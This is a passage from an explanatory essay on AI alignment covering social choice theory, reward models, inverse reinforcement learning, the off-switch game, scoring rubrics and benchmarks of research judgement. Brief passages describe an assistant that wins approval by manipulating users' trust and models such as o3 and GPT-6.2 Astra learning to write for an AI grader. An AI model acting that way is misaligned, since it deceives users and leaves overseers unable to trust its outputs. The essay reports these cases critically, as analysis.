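The philosopher John Broome gave a different reply in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). "Better than" may have a blurred boundary, as "bald" does. No exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and for some men, "he is bald" is neither true nor false. Similarly, for a range of salaries abroad, it may be neither true nor false that moving is better. Premises 1 and 3 are claims that moving is not better, so on this view they aren't true and the argument fails.

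Chang responds that we can settle a vague case by decree. If we agree to call a man bald when he has fewer than 10,000 hairs, nothing remains to argue about. But if the woman tosses a coin to settle whether freedom or security makes for the better life, the question still seems open. The reply is good but not conclusive, because the high stakes might explain her unease about the coin toss. Few people would be comfortable tossing a coin to decide whether a borderline patient counts as dead, even if "dead" is merely vague.

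If the small-improvement argument works, it still leaves open whether the two options can be compared at all. Chang argues that they can. Her argument starts with an offer abroad so bad that staying is clearly better, then raises the salary by $100 at a time until it reaches the real offer. A step that small seems unable to turn two comparable options into incomparable ones, so staying and the real offer must be comparable. Since neither is better and they are not equal, Chang says that they are *on a par*. The argument's weakness is that the same kind of reasoning by small steps can also appear to prove that a man with a full head of hair is bald.

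A machine can allow for hard choices whichever side of this dispute is right. Suppose the move brings $12,000 a year more, and the woman can say only that her political freedom is worth somewhere between $5,000 and $20,000. The machine could rank one option above another only if it is better at every figure in that range. It would then rank the offer with the extra $100 above the offer without it, but would rank neither moving nor staying above the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations that can leave such options unranked, and cite experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

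### Three people who go round in a circle

A group may lack a consistent ranking even if every member has one. This could happen, for example, if three people had to agree on what to do with our burglar.

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | Prison | Probation | Treatment |
| Ben | Probation | Treatment | Prison |
| Clara | Treatment | Prison | Probation |

Amina wants him punished, and doesn't consider treatment a punishment. Ben wants him to keep his job. Clara wants fewer burglaries, and thinks that if he won't get treatment for his addiction, prison will at least keep him out of people's houses.

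Amina and Clara prefer prison to probation, Amina and Ben prefer probation to treatment, and Ben and Clara prefer treatment to prison. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, which is called a *majority cycle*. Whoever sets the order of voting can decide the result. If the three vote between prison and probation first, and then between the winner and treatment, treatment wins. If they start with probation and treatment, prison wins.

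In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. His theorem covers every rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking. He set these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
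- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. (This is "independence of irrelevant alternatives".)
- No one person's preferences always prevail, whatever everybody else wants.

No rule meets all five. Each way out gives something up:

| Escape | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Use majority voting only where people's rankings share a suitable pattern | Working for all rankings |
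| Accept cycles, or leave some options unranked | A complete ranking without cycles |
| Fix the ranking by custom | Following unanimous wishes |
| Let rankings of other options count | Independence |
| Let one person decide | The ban on dictators |
| Ask how strongly people feel, and compare the answers | Arrow's restriction to rankings |

The first escape would work for our three people if Clara ranked probation second and prison third. Nobody would then rank probation last, and it would beat each of the other options by two votes to one. But a group can't count on its members having rankings that fit this pattern. To compare how strongly people feel, we would need some way to tell whether Clara's "very strongly" means as much as Ben's.

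Most practical voting rules give up independence. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, show how much then depends on the choice of rule. Their example has 23 voters and three options, which could be our three sentences:

| Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Prison | Probation | Treatment |
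| 4 | Prison | Treatment | Probation |
| 9 | Probation | Treatment | Prison |
| 4 | Treatment | Prison | Probation |
| 2 | Treatment | Probation | Prison |

Three voting methods choose three different sentences from the same ballots. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. Treatment wins with 25 points, ahead of probation with 24 and prison with 20. Instant runoff removes treatment, which has the fewest first places, and prison then beats probation by 12 votes to 11. The three majorities form a cycle, so ranked pairs ignores the narrowest one and chooses probation.

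The Borda count gives up independence, so how voters rank prison can affect whether treatment or probation wins. Suppose two of the nine voters who put probation first move prison from third place to second. Treatment drops to 23 points and probation wins, although no voter has changed which of those two they prefer.

### What AI developers could borrow from voting theory

Companies that train language models on many people's judgements already use a rule for combining those judgements, usually without saying so. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain that standard reward models, given unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, rank answers as a Borda count would. Such a model favours answers that few people object to over answers that some love and others hate. If developers first replace each split vote with the majority's verdict,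 as many do, the ranking instead follows Copeland's rule, which counts how many other answers each answer beats by majority.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose openly the rule for combining people's judgments. They propose having a jury rather than a single rater rank each set of answers, then combining the jury's rankings by a stated rule before training on them. Alternatively, a model could learn how different kinds of people rate answers and then simulate the ratings of a representative population. For a disputed question, the system could also give several answers that together reflect what the raters want.

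They also list properties that a good rule should have. One is that adding a near copy of an option should not change which of the other options wins. Suppose 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split their votes evenly, the Indian restaurant wins with 48% against 26% for each floor. Language models produce many nearly identical answers, so this property matters more when choosing among their answers than among restaurants. The Borda count is very vulnerable to this problem.

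Raters may also misreport what they think. If two people rate an answer 6 and a third honestly rates it 3, the average is 5. By saying 0 instead, the third rater can lower the average to 4. The median, or middle rating, is 6 either way, so the third rater gains nothing by exaggerating.

These ideas would make combining opinions more honest, but they can't determine whose opinions to include. Conitzer and colleagues would ideally consider everyone the system affects, but they suggest selecting a smaller group with methods like those used for citizens' assemblies. Simulating a population is more doubtful, because it may predict what people would say but doesn't give them a vote.

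### From "people want this" to "this should be done"

Even if no Act told judges what to consider, the public's wish to see our burglar in prison would not by itself show that a court should send him there. That takes a second premise:

1. Most people want the burglar to go to prison.
2. Courts should do what most people want.
3. So the court should send him to prison.

A machine can check the first premise by asking people. The second is a claim about what should happen, so a survey can't establish it. Even if everyone surveyed agreed with it, that would be one more fact about what people think, and we would need another premise to conclude that courts should act on it. In 1739 Hume made the general point that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do.

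People's wishes still matter. If a guest asks for tea, that is usually reason enough to bring it, because hardly anyone disputes the unstated premise that a host should meet harmless requests. People disagree far more about the premise about courts, and they will usually disagree about the premises needed for AI systems that affect many people too.

Gabriel concludes that training AI on people's existing choices is not enough to make it ethical. Developers could have it imitate a moral expert, but they would first have to decide who the expert is. He thinks developers need to find principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and need not identify the true moral theory. In reply to a later version of this proposal, Großmann says that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is correct, but the move can still be worth making,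 because people who will never agree on the burglar's sentence may well agree that a court should set it.

### Are fixed values a trap?

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, builds the gap between facts and values into a wider argument against giving AI any fixed statement of values, whether as a formula, a reward model or a list of principles. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Facts about what people choose cannot establish what a machine ought to value.
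2. Human values conflict and have no common measure, so no consistent formula can represent them completely.
3. AI changes the world it works in, and with it the meaning of words such as "consent", so a fixed statement of values will come to fit badly.
4. The known remedy for each of these problems relies on something that another of them rules out.
5. So fixed values alone are not enough to keep a system aligned as it becomes more capable and independent.

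If people's values conflict, more data on their choices will include those conflicts, so collecting it may not narrow the first gap. Developers could also keep several objectives separate, as in the case of the woman deciding whether to move. But a machine that has to act must eventually pick one option, and the objectives may change meaning in the meantime.

Spizzirri illustrates that change with an assistant trained to get users' consent before doing anything important. At first "consent" means explicit approval. Later the assistant still gets approval every time, but it has become so good at winning users' trust that they approve things they would otherwise have refused, and their approval no longer protects them.

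The first premise is true but doesn't count against fixed values in particular. Children also learn values partly by watching what people do, and developers can state the missing premise and defend it. A choice might express a conviction, a whim or a misunderstanding, and Spizzirri treats this ambiguity as part of the same gap. But the ambiguity is mostly due to a lack of evidence, and asking the person would often help. The second premise is a problem for every decision-maker. For example, a judge who thinks that mercy and deserved punishment can't be measured on a common scale still has to pass a sentence.

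The third premise is the strongest, and the case of consent is convincing. But fixed wording can be read in new ways. In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court applied an eighteenth-century text to phone records. Similarly, a capable model might recognise that approval won by manipulation is not consent. Spizzirri could answer that training has also fixed how the model interprets the word. Regular retraining would help, but Spizzirri calls the result a "fresher dead snapshot" and wants systems whose values keep developing as they interact with people.

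Such a system might develop worse values, and people could find it hard to tell. Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one that works, accepts fixed values for limited, supervised tools, and says the argument does not prove every fixed approach must fail. The argument gives developers a good reason to make sure people can revise a system's values, but much less reason to let the system revise its own.

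### Standards for a role instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would stop treating preferences as the target. They want each AI system to meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. Preferences would still be evidence about what people value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences change, can be incomplete, and sometimes come from addiction or oppression, so it's often unclear which of a person's preferences a machine should serve. Adding up many people's preferences can also go wrong. If most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, the total leaves out the writers' claim to a veto. They add that companies already train models by role-specific standards, whatever they call it. A rater who judges whether an answer is helpful or truthful applies a standard for assistants, and may not personally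 want the answer.

The smoker's request shows the appeal of this, because the right response depends on what the system is for, even though his preferences stay the same. An online shop should sell cigarettes to an adult who orders them. A clinic's programme for giving up smoking should decline to order any. A general assistant might remind him of what he asked for three weeks ago and place the order if he still wants it.

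One answer from people who defend preferences is to use better ones, such as those a person would have after learning more and thinking longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this answer where someone has simply been mistaken. The answer doesn't help when a person changes through addiction or by taking up a new way of life, because the later preferences may be no better informed than the earlier ones.

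Another answer to the critics comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which points out that a reward function can express any desired behaviour and could, with small changes, encode any of Gabriel's six targets, though it may not be the best way to encode norms. This is true, but it helps only once someone has decided what to reward.

The most formal defence is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that every person and the AI system obey the standard axioms of rational choice, that they all have the same beliefs, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then the system's score for any outcome must be a weighted sum of the individuals' scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that real preferences are often too incomplete for the axioms, and that rational people need not obey them. Comparing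 one person's score with another's also requires a judgement about values. Still, the unanimity condition is hard to give up. If everyone affected by a role's standard would rather change it, there is little reason to keep it, so preferences seem to matter for choosing the standards even if they are not the target.

People may also fail to agree on a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms that people would agree to if they bargained, or letting groups run separate systems where this harms nobody else. Working out what people would agree to requires much of the same knowledge as working out what they prefer. A court also can't offer Amina, Ben and Clara a separate sentence each. The court already has an agreed role and standards written by Parliament, but those standards don't rank the five purposes of sentencing.

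## Whether a machine can learn what people want

After developers decide whom a machine should serve, and whether it should follow those people's preferences, their interests or an agreed standard, the machine still has to find out what that target requires. It can watch what people do, ask them questions, or learn from their ratings of its answers. Each method needs an assumption about how people's words and choices relate to what they want, and the machine can't infer that assumption from the words and choices themselves.

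### Working back from behaviour to goals

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to find a reward that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early methods for it in 2000. A machine that only copied a person's behaviour could do no better than that person and might fail in a new setting. If a machine instead learns that a driver wants to get home quickly without hitting anything, it can plan a route through a town where it has never seen her drive.

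The tenant's choice of flat shows how the inference works. She took the near flat, at £1,200 a month and 20 minutes from work, over the cheap one, at £1,000 and 50 minutes. That makes sense if each minute off her commute is worth at least £6.67 a month to her. Suppose she had also turned down a third flat at £1,500, five minutes from work. It would have saved her another 15 minutes for another £300, so each minute would have to be worth less than £20 a month. The two choices together would put her trade-off weight between £6.67 and £20.

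This assumes that she chooses correctly. Many methods allow for mistakes but treat them as random, and as more common when two options are close in value. They can handle an occasional slip, but not a mistake she makes every time. Suppose a minute is really worth £10 to her, but she always imagines that a 50-minute journey takes 35. The near flat then seems to save only 15 minutes, worth £150, for an extra £200 in rent, so she takes the cheap flat. A machine would infer that a minute is worth less than £6.67 to her. If she keeps making this mistake, more observations will only make the machine more confident in the wrong figure.

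The obvious remedy is to learn her typical mistakes along with her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't reveal both. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores what the person might do in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. If π stands for the behaviour, then

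p(R) = π

The proof assumes that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is a large advantage. Even so, every possible reward function fits the person's behaviour, because some planner turns each one into that behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

Imagine a chess player who keeps losing. At least four explanations fit all her moves:

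| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Badly |
| To lose | Well |
| Nothing | By habit, whatever the goal |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Perfectly |

Watching more games won't help, because the four explanations predict the same moves in every game.

A machine that acted on the wrong explanation could do her a lot of harm, and Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show how much. Suppose that under some reward function the best possible result is 10, the worst is 0, and the machine's plan achieves 7, which is 3 short of the best. Under the opposite reward function, which fits her behaviour just as well, the same plan falls 7 short. The two shortfalls add up to 10 for any plan, so one of them must be at least 5. The machine therefore can't rule out an error at least half as bad as the worst one possible.

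Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in this kind of inference. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change what someone should do. Watching a perfect planner in enough different settings can resolve most of the other ambiguities, but the one between goals and mistakes remains no matter how many settings the machine observes.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

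When several theories fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might hope that "she wants to win and plays badly" is the simplest account of the chess player. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it probably isn't, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would write out the explanation:

1. Any planner and reward that explain her behaviour are enough to reproduce it, so they can't be much simpler than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
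2. The explanation that she wants nothing and acts by habit adds only a few lines to that description. So does the explanation that she wants to make exactly the moves she makes.
3. So these two are among the simplest explanations.
4. A sensible explanation has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is, so it is probably longer.

For the fourth step they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human error would have to include the size of every such effect.

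They also show that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the reward in the sensible explanation and instructing the planner to pursue the opposite of whatever it is given leaves the behaviour unchanged, because the two reversals cancel out. The resulting program is hardly any longer.

The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it only as a conjecture. An account of human error may be very long and still be the shortest way to describe what people do, especially if their behaviour does come from goals and flawed planning. The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the universe with a single law that lists everything that ever happens, but few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

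However, this objection doesn't help with the more dangerous error of reversing the goal. A physicist may not mind which of two theories is true if they always predict the same observations, but a machine helping the chess player has to know whether she wants to win or lose.

### What a few assumptions can do

People work out one another's goals all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, and hope that a small set of them would let a machine infer the rest from enough data.

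A machine could work out what the chess player wants from the modest assumption that people are usually better at getting what they want than someone who acts at random. Even a poor player nearly always beats an opponent who picks legal moves at random, while someone who wanted to lose would try to let that opponent win. A few such games would show the machine that she wants to win. If the machine also assumes that people care about the results of their games and not about making one particular series of moves, it can rule out the two odd explanations.

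The machine could also ask the player what she wants, but her answer is more behaviour that it has to interpret. "I want to win" is good evidence only if people usually report their wants honestly. A hustler who loses the first game on purpose, so that his opponent will raise the stakes, would also say this.

Few people would object to these assumptions, but machines also need others that people dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Everyone can agree that the tenant who misjudges her journey is making a mistake, but it is much less clear whether a smoker's craving is something he wants or something that stops him from getting what he wants. A programmer who classifies the craving either way has partly decided for the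 smoker what he wants.

The theorem leaves open the possibility that machines can learn what people want, but it shows that someone must first decide what counts as a mistake, and that this decision is partly about values. A bad decision can be worse than caution, since Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a machine with a wrong model of someone's goals may confidently make disastrous choices.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

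Russell's answer to that danger is to build machines that treat their objective as uncertain. Usually a programmer gives a machine an objective and the machine treats it as correct. Russell would have the machine assume that only the person knows the objective, and learn about it while helping them. The reason, as Duffey (2026) summarises it in *Admissibility Alignment*, is that treating objectives as fixed and known leads to systematic misalignment.

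*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, treats learning what a person wants as a game. A person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. A robot that watches a woman make her morning coffee should then learn to bring her coffee, whereas one that simply copied her goals would want coffee itself. The game also gives the person a reason to teach. If she knows the robot is watching, she may do better by making her aims obvious, even if she does the task less efficiently.

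Their 2017 paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, asks when such a robot would let a person stop it. The reasoning is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose an office assistant program is thinking of deleting a folder of old drafts. Deleting it is worth +2 if nobody needs the drafts, because it frees some space, and −3 if somebody does. The program thinks that these are equally likely. If it deletes the folder without asking, it can expect

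0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5

Doing nothing is worth 0. If the program asks someone who always answers correctly, it deletes the folder only when nobody needs it, so asking is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. The program has a reason to ask even though nobody has ordered it to.

Now suppose that the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. Half the time the drafts are useless, and the person correctly agrees to the deletion with probability 1 − *e*. The other half of the time somebody needs them, and the person wrongly agrees with probability *e*. Asking is then worth

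0.5 × 2 × (1 − *e*) − 0.5 × 3 × *e* = 1 − 2.5*e*

When *e* is 0.1, asking is worth 0.75. At 0.4 it is worth nothing, and above that the program would do better to leave the folder alone. If the time people lose to each question subtracts 0.2 from the value of asking, the limit on *e* falls to 0.32.

The program also has less reason to ask as it becomes more confident:

| Program's belief that nobody needs the drafts | Delete | Do nothing | Ask someone who never errs | Ask someone who errs 10% of the time |
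|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 1.75 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.70 |

At 95% confidence, the program should ask only someone who errs less than about 7% of the time. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But suppose the true chance is still 50%, and the program estimates 95% because it misinterpreted the evidence. It will delete the folder without asking and lose 0.5 on average, whereas asking the person who errs 10% of the time would have gained 0.75.

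The proposal is therefore a good way to handle a machine's uncertainty, but it can't protect people when the machine is more certain than it should be. The machine also needs an estimate of *e*, which is an assumption about how people's answers relate to what they want, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem arises again. The calculation also assumes that the person has a right answer to give. If the program asked Boston's families about school hours, it would receive thousands of sincere answers that conflict.

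Current language models do some of this without necessarily making such a calculation. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's account of a model it released in 2026, the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions where it can but waits before making consequential decisions.

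That is the developer's description, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports that most of the feedback on a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was negative. He writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. The same post quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis, which gave Astra 37.6% on the alignment part of a test of professional work, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked permission before acting and kept personal data private. The two findings are compatible, because a model can learn when to ask permission and still misunderstand the task.

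### Reward models and hidden disagreement

A reward model predicts which of two answers raters will prefer by giving each answer a score. If answers A and B have scores *r*A and *r*B, the standard formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. For each recorded choice, training raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the other, with larger changes when the model had given that choice a low chance. The scores stop changing when the predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

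Suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time. The formula gives 60% when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, so the model learns that gap. It learns the same gap whether every rater picks A 60% of the time, or 60% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B.

The difference matters to the people who receive the answers. Suppose A is a condolence letter with a prayer and B is one without. If everybody is nearly indifferent, a system that always writes A will upset nobody much. If the population is divided, it will give four people in ten a letter they would never have chosen, and some may find it offensive. The single score does not show which situation the system is in.

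Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell studied this problem in a 2023 paper on *distributional preference learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data, such as the rater's income, or whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training combines the different views by a Borda count, one of the voting rules discussed earlier. With enough data, it ranks each answer by the share of comparisons that answer would win against all the other possible answers.

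A Borda count has a particular weakness here, because it ignores how much each person stands to lose. One of the paper's examples is an assistant that helps school leavers apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about grants for poor students. Suppose that eight users in ten gain 1 each from an answer that leaves the grants out, and the other two lose 10 each because they never hear of the money. The raters prefer the shorter answer by 80 to 20, so the reward model scores it higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. Yet the ten users together are worse off by 12. (This assumes that we can compare gains and losses between people.)

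The proposed remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer. A wide range is a sign that hidden context is affecting the ratings. A cautious system can choose answers whose lowest plausible score is still acceptable. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on data in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and found that the reward model became less likely to favour a harmful answer that was very helpful to someone with bad intentions.

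Detecting a disagreement is better than averaging it away, but it doesn't show whose view should prevail. Caution makes sense when one group would suffer serious harm. If it were applied to every dispute, however, any small group that strongly disliked an answer would have almost a veto.

### Scoring guides where no automatic check exists

A comparison shows which answer a rater preferred but not why. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used written scoring guides, often called rubrics, to train models on tasks that have no automatic check. For each question, someone lists things that a good answer should or shouldn't contain and assigns points to each. A second language model marks which items the answer meets, and the points become the reward.

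OpenAI released a large collection of such guides, HealthBench, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors helped to write 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. Suppose a user describes a crushing pain in the chest, and the guide has three items:

| Criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance | +10 | Yes | No |
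| Asks how long the pain has lasted | +3 | No | Yes |
| States a diagnosis as certain | −6 | Yes | No |

An answer can earn at most 13 points. The first answer scores (10 − 6)/13, or 0.31, and the second scores 3/13, or 0.23, so training would favour the first. If another doctor thought false certainty was twice as bad and set the penalty at −12, the first answer would score −0.15 and training would favour the second. These points are trade-off weights, like the value the tenant puts on a minute of her time.

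Training with guides seems to work. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI compared it with training in which a model gave each answer one overall mark. Their best version of training with guides scored up to about 30% higher on HealthBench. Breaking a judgement into small questions probably makes the grader more reliable, because it is easier to tell whether an answer mentions an ambulance than whether it deserves seven out of ten.

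People can also read a guide and object to it. A patients' group could argue for changing the −6 to −12, but it could hardly dispute the millions of numbers inside a reward model. However, a guide has the weakness described in the theorem about omitted goods. An answer earns nothing for a virtue that the writers forgot to list, so training may make answers worse in that respect to gain points elsewhere.

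A model may also learn to write for the grader, as OpenAI's o3 did in the tests that measured whose preferences it followed. Mowshowitz has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing answers that an AI grader will score highly, which may not match what the user intended. This is one commentator's view, but scoring guides make such a failure quite likely, because the same kind of model writes the answer and marks it.

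### How well models predict experts' judgements

If a model could predict what experts would think of an answer, developers could use its predictions where they have no automatic check and too few experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with research on AI safety. In its benchmark, a model reads two proposals and has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

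Before the discussions, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Afterwards, the judgements a researcher felt strongly confident about matched the preferences of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

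The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. The others scored as low as about 41%, and none of them clearly differed from chance. With only 92 pairs, each score could easily be ten points too high or too low, so the ranking means little. But the others included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Their results suggest that a model can be very good at other work without sharing these researchers' preferences.

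Some of the failures have mundane causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's estimate by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 scored 60% with the scoring guide and 46% without it, and it scored 69% on pairs that came from different questions. Better instructions may therefore close part of the gap.

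The human judgements used as the target are also rather unreliable. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, about six minutes each, before they discussed them. A LessWrong reader commenting on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The 77% also applies only to pairs that somebody found easy. On most of the original pairs, there was hardly any shared judgement for a model to predict.

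Models look better when researchers measure results instead of agreement. *TasteVal* (2026) scores models on how well the experiments they choose turn out, and the best model beat the human experts. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place, but adds that *TasteVal* may mostly measure experimental design, that one critic found serious problems in it, and that some answers may have leaked. Even so, the contrast with TASTE isn't surprising, because an experiment's outcome doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. Choosing a good experiment is therefore closer to a problem whose solution can be tested.

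Two other studies from November 2026 compared models with working researchers, and their findings seem at first to contradict each other. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 in four fields, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models proposed much the same tasks and methods as the researchers, but rarely the same concrete plans. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

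The models were weak at concrete plans in the first study and strong at them in the second. Apart from the difference in subject, the most likely reason is that *IdeaTaste* scored models on how well they matched what people did, while Hall and Myers asked which design was better. A model that differs from researchers could be better than they are, but in *IdeaTaste* it was usually worse, since experts who didn't know the source of each proposal gave the lowest marks to those that resembled no human paper.

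### Moral and political judgements

Models have done better at predicting the opinions of ordinary people. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The model matched 69% of people's answers. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. It had far more information about each person than the models in TASTE, which had none about the individual researchers unless they received examples.

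Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans compare GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas with advice from "The Ethicist", a column in The New York Times. People rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. But they were judging how the advice seemed to them, and language models are good at sounding considerate. The study usefully shows that many people would accept such advice, but it does not show that the advice was right.

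Another 2025 study, by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, found that the language models they tested favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was reworded. For example, a model might answer "no" to both "Should I report my colleague?" and "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?" Rating single answers would not reveal this fault. The models dated from around 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent, but the order effects in TASTE suggest that the problem remains.

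### Predicting a verdict, having reasons for it, and having the right to give it

A model can predict a judgement without having any reason for it. When Baig and colleagues gave models examples of the researchers' earlier preferences, some models predicted better, but their written explanations often relied on shortcuts such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Knowing that a researcher usually prefers interpretability may help predict their next score, but it gives someone deciding what to fund no reason to think that the proposal is any good.

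When the researchers discussed the proposals, they sometimes pointed out that the other had misread one, and sometimes argued about whether a technique would work. Either could give someone a reason to change a score. If a machine had told them only that most of their colleagues preferred the other proposal, they would have learned that they might be wrong, but not what they might have got wrong. A model can also give reasons, and people can check many of them regardless of how they were produced. For example, a researcher who is told that a proposed experiment lacks a control group can check the proposal.

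A model could also have good reasons and predict badly. If it noticed a flaw that all ten researchers had missed, TASTE would mark its answer wrong. The benchmark can't distinguish this from poor judgement, although the models' explanations don't suggest that it happened often.

Neither accurate predictions nor good reasons give a model the right to decide, just as the letting agent who could predict the tenant's choice had no right to sign her lease. A research funder might let a model choose between proposals because it is cheap and its choices usually match the experts'. The model would then have the authority the funder gave it, but without that permission its choices would only be forecasts, even if they had always been right.

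## Whether choosing the problem is part of intelligence

A consultant who answers every question brilliantly but never notices that the client has asked the wrong one lacks something, and many people would call it intelligence. If they are right, a machine could solve every problem people gave it and still not be fully intelligent. They might also expect a fully intelligent machine to choose good problems by itself. The argument for counting the choice of problem as part of intelligence runs like this:

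1. Intelligence is the mental ability that lets someone act well in many kinds of situation.
2. Acting well often requires deciding what the problem is.
3. For a value-dependent problem, no amount of solving ability supplies that decision.
4. So solving ability is not the whole of intelligence.

Premise 2 is hard to dispute. In an old management story, the tenants of an office block complain that the lifts are slow, and engineers work out the price of faster motors. Someone else decides that the real problem is boredom and puts mirrors beside the lifts, which stops the complaints. The owner wanted fewer complaints, so counting them could test either idea. Boston's officials had no such test when they decided how much a family's routine should count against a later school start for teenagers. Choosing a problem can therefore mean finding a better way to reach an aim, as with the mirrors, or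 deciding what the aim is.

The argument is weaker in two other places. "Acting well" in premise 1 could mean only achieving one's aims, or it could also require having good aims. And the conclusion follows only if the missing decision comes from an ability. A tenant who finally decides that a minute's travel is worth £10 a month to her may have made up her mind without using any skill.

### Intelligence with the goal supplied

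The best-known formal definition takes acting well to mean achieving aims. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, reviewed definitions by psychologists and concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π** is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the chance of each possible action after everything that has happened so far.
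- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
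- **Υ(π)** is the agent's intelligence.

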